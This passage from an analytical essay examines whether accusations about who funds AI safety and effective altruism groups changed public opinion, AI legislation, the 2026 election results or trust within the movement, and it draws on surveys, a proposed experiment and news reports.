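A researcher could separate these causes by telling some people, chosen at random, who funds AI safety groups. No such experiment seems to have been published, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a related one, in which 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them about a policy issue. The chatbot shifted their views by 13.1 points when they knew only that it was an AI, practically the same as when they knew nothing about it. When they also learned that it meant to persuade them and saw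 its instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The researchers disclosed the chatbot's purpose, though, and people may care less about a donor's name.

A similar experiment on AI safety could give three groups the same warning about AI. One group would learn nothing about the organisation's funding, the second would learn that its donors had invested in Anthropic, and the third would learn that its donors had no stake in any AI company. Everyone would then say how much they trusted the organisation, how dangerous they thought AI was, and whether they supported a particular law. If only trust fell in the second group, the accusation would have damaged the organisation's credibility without changing opinion about AI.

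The groups would have to be large. If about half of people support the law, a study that wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference needs this many people in each group:

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The total is about 4,700 people, fewer than Rethink Priorities surveyed in 2025. A fourth group could read an argument against regulation and learn that AI investors had paid for it, to test whether the accusation works equally well against both sides.

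### Lawmakers

Congressional staff were much more likely than voters to have read Politico's articles about Open Philanthropy, and the articles led to some action. In 2023, members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST to ask how its new institute would award grants, and Ted Cruz questioned RAND the next year. Both were demands for information about influence on policy, and neither changed a law.

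The accusations also did not stop governments from acting. Biden signed his executive order on AI 17 days after Politico's article about the Horizon fellows. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 while opponents were calling it an effective altruist bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but he did not mention its supporters' funding in his veto message. He may have had reasons he did not state, but he signed SB 53 a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after Sacks's post about the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Both states ended up with milder rules than the safety groups first wanted, but industry lobbying alone could explain that.

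Safety advocates have had less success in Washington, where Congress has passed no comparable law. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, months before Sacks made either of his charges. Since the administration already opposed such rules, the attacks on effective altruism look more like a defense of its position than the reason for it.

Some members of Congress continued to listen to people the donors fund. In autumn 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The witnesses included the president of METR and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Tallinn supports both groups. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, was among the senators. The newsletter also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said that a meeting he had arranged with one representative grew to about six,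 "frantically asking a bunch of questions". Mowshowitz and Soares both want stricter rules and may exaggerate their side's success, but the witness list is public record.

### Money as a campaign issue

In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, voters heard a direct accusation about money against Alex Bores, a candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act. During a televised debate, the AI-backed group Think Big ran an advertisement claiming that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him, Fortune (2026) reported. The next advertisement supported Bores and mocked "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors".

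Bores lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and the pro-regulation group Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned that this "isn't a simple tale" of the industry's money working. Each side had accused the other of serving rich donors, so the effect of either accusation can't be determined from the result.

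The general election in November went better for the safety advocates. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won (59%), including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written state AI laws in California and Colorado. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, 41 of 48 (85%) with two races still uncalled, but it had backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost several of its riskier races, including one in South Carolina where it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator.

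AI does not explain most of this. Trump was unpopular, and the Democrats won decisively across the country. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, points out that AI came closest to being directly on the ballot in local measures about data centres. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But people tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly. When the pollster David Shor had voters rank issues earlier that autumn, AI came 22nd out of 39, even after a sharp rise.

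Democrats also turned the complaint about billionaires against the AI industry. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that several winning candidates had campaigned on unease about data centres, and that some members of Congress saw the results as a mandate to confront technology companies. Senator Ed Markey promised their chief executives so many subpoenas that they would "need to plant new forests". By then, the rich backers Democrats were attacking were mostly Elon Musk, Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

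### The movement's own members

The scandal had its clearest measured effect inside effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers responses from 1,312 people in the movement, collected in December 2022 in a survey run with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Of these, 31% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with it publicly. More people said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's main organisations (58%) than about its principles (25%).

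Average satisfaction with the community had fallen by 0.54 points, and the median from 8 to 7. Rethink Priorities called the fall small. A commenter on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA* thought it "very large considering the scale", and the loss of trust supports that view better than the satisfaction score does. People who had already left in disgust were also unlikely to fill in the survey.

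Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*, a later survey, found that trust in the main organisations had not recovered and was slightly lower than in December 2022. It also found that 41% agreed that the movement had a "vacuum of leadership". People who prioritised longtermist causes such as AI had been less troubled by FTX than those who prioritised global poverty, so AI safety may have lost fewer supporters within the movement than other causes did.

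Some prominent people, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, now avoid the effective altruist label. Open Philanthropy also changed its name, but this is weaker evidence that it was distancing itself from the movement, because neither the old name nor the new one mentions effective altruism and only 4% of Americans said they had heard of Open Philanthropy. It presented the change as part of its plan to work with more donors.

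By late 2026 the movement's leaders were describing a recovery. Zachary Robinson cited a New York conference as a sign of it, but AFP gave no attendance figure. The conference took place about a month after the administration's campaign began, so the attacks had at least not kept everyone away.

Giving appears to have recovered too. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, said that his organisation took "a hit from FTX" but had "more than recovered", according to Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times. Gizmodo puts the organisation's donations at $1.2 billion in 2024 and about $2 billion in 2025. Its members gave only $22.7 million in 2021, so the larger figures probably measure something much broader than members' yearly donations. Much of the expected growth also comes from Anthropic's employees and founders, whose shares would have made them rich whatever the public thought of effective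 altruism.
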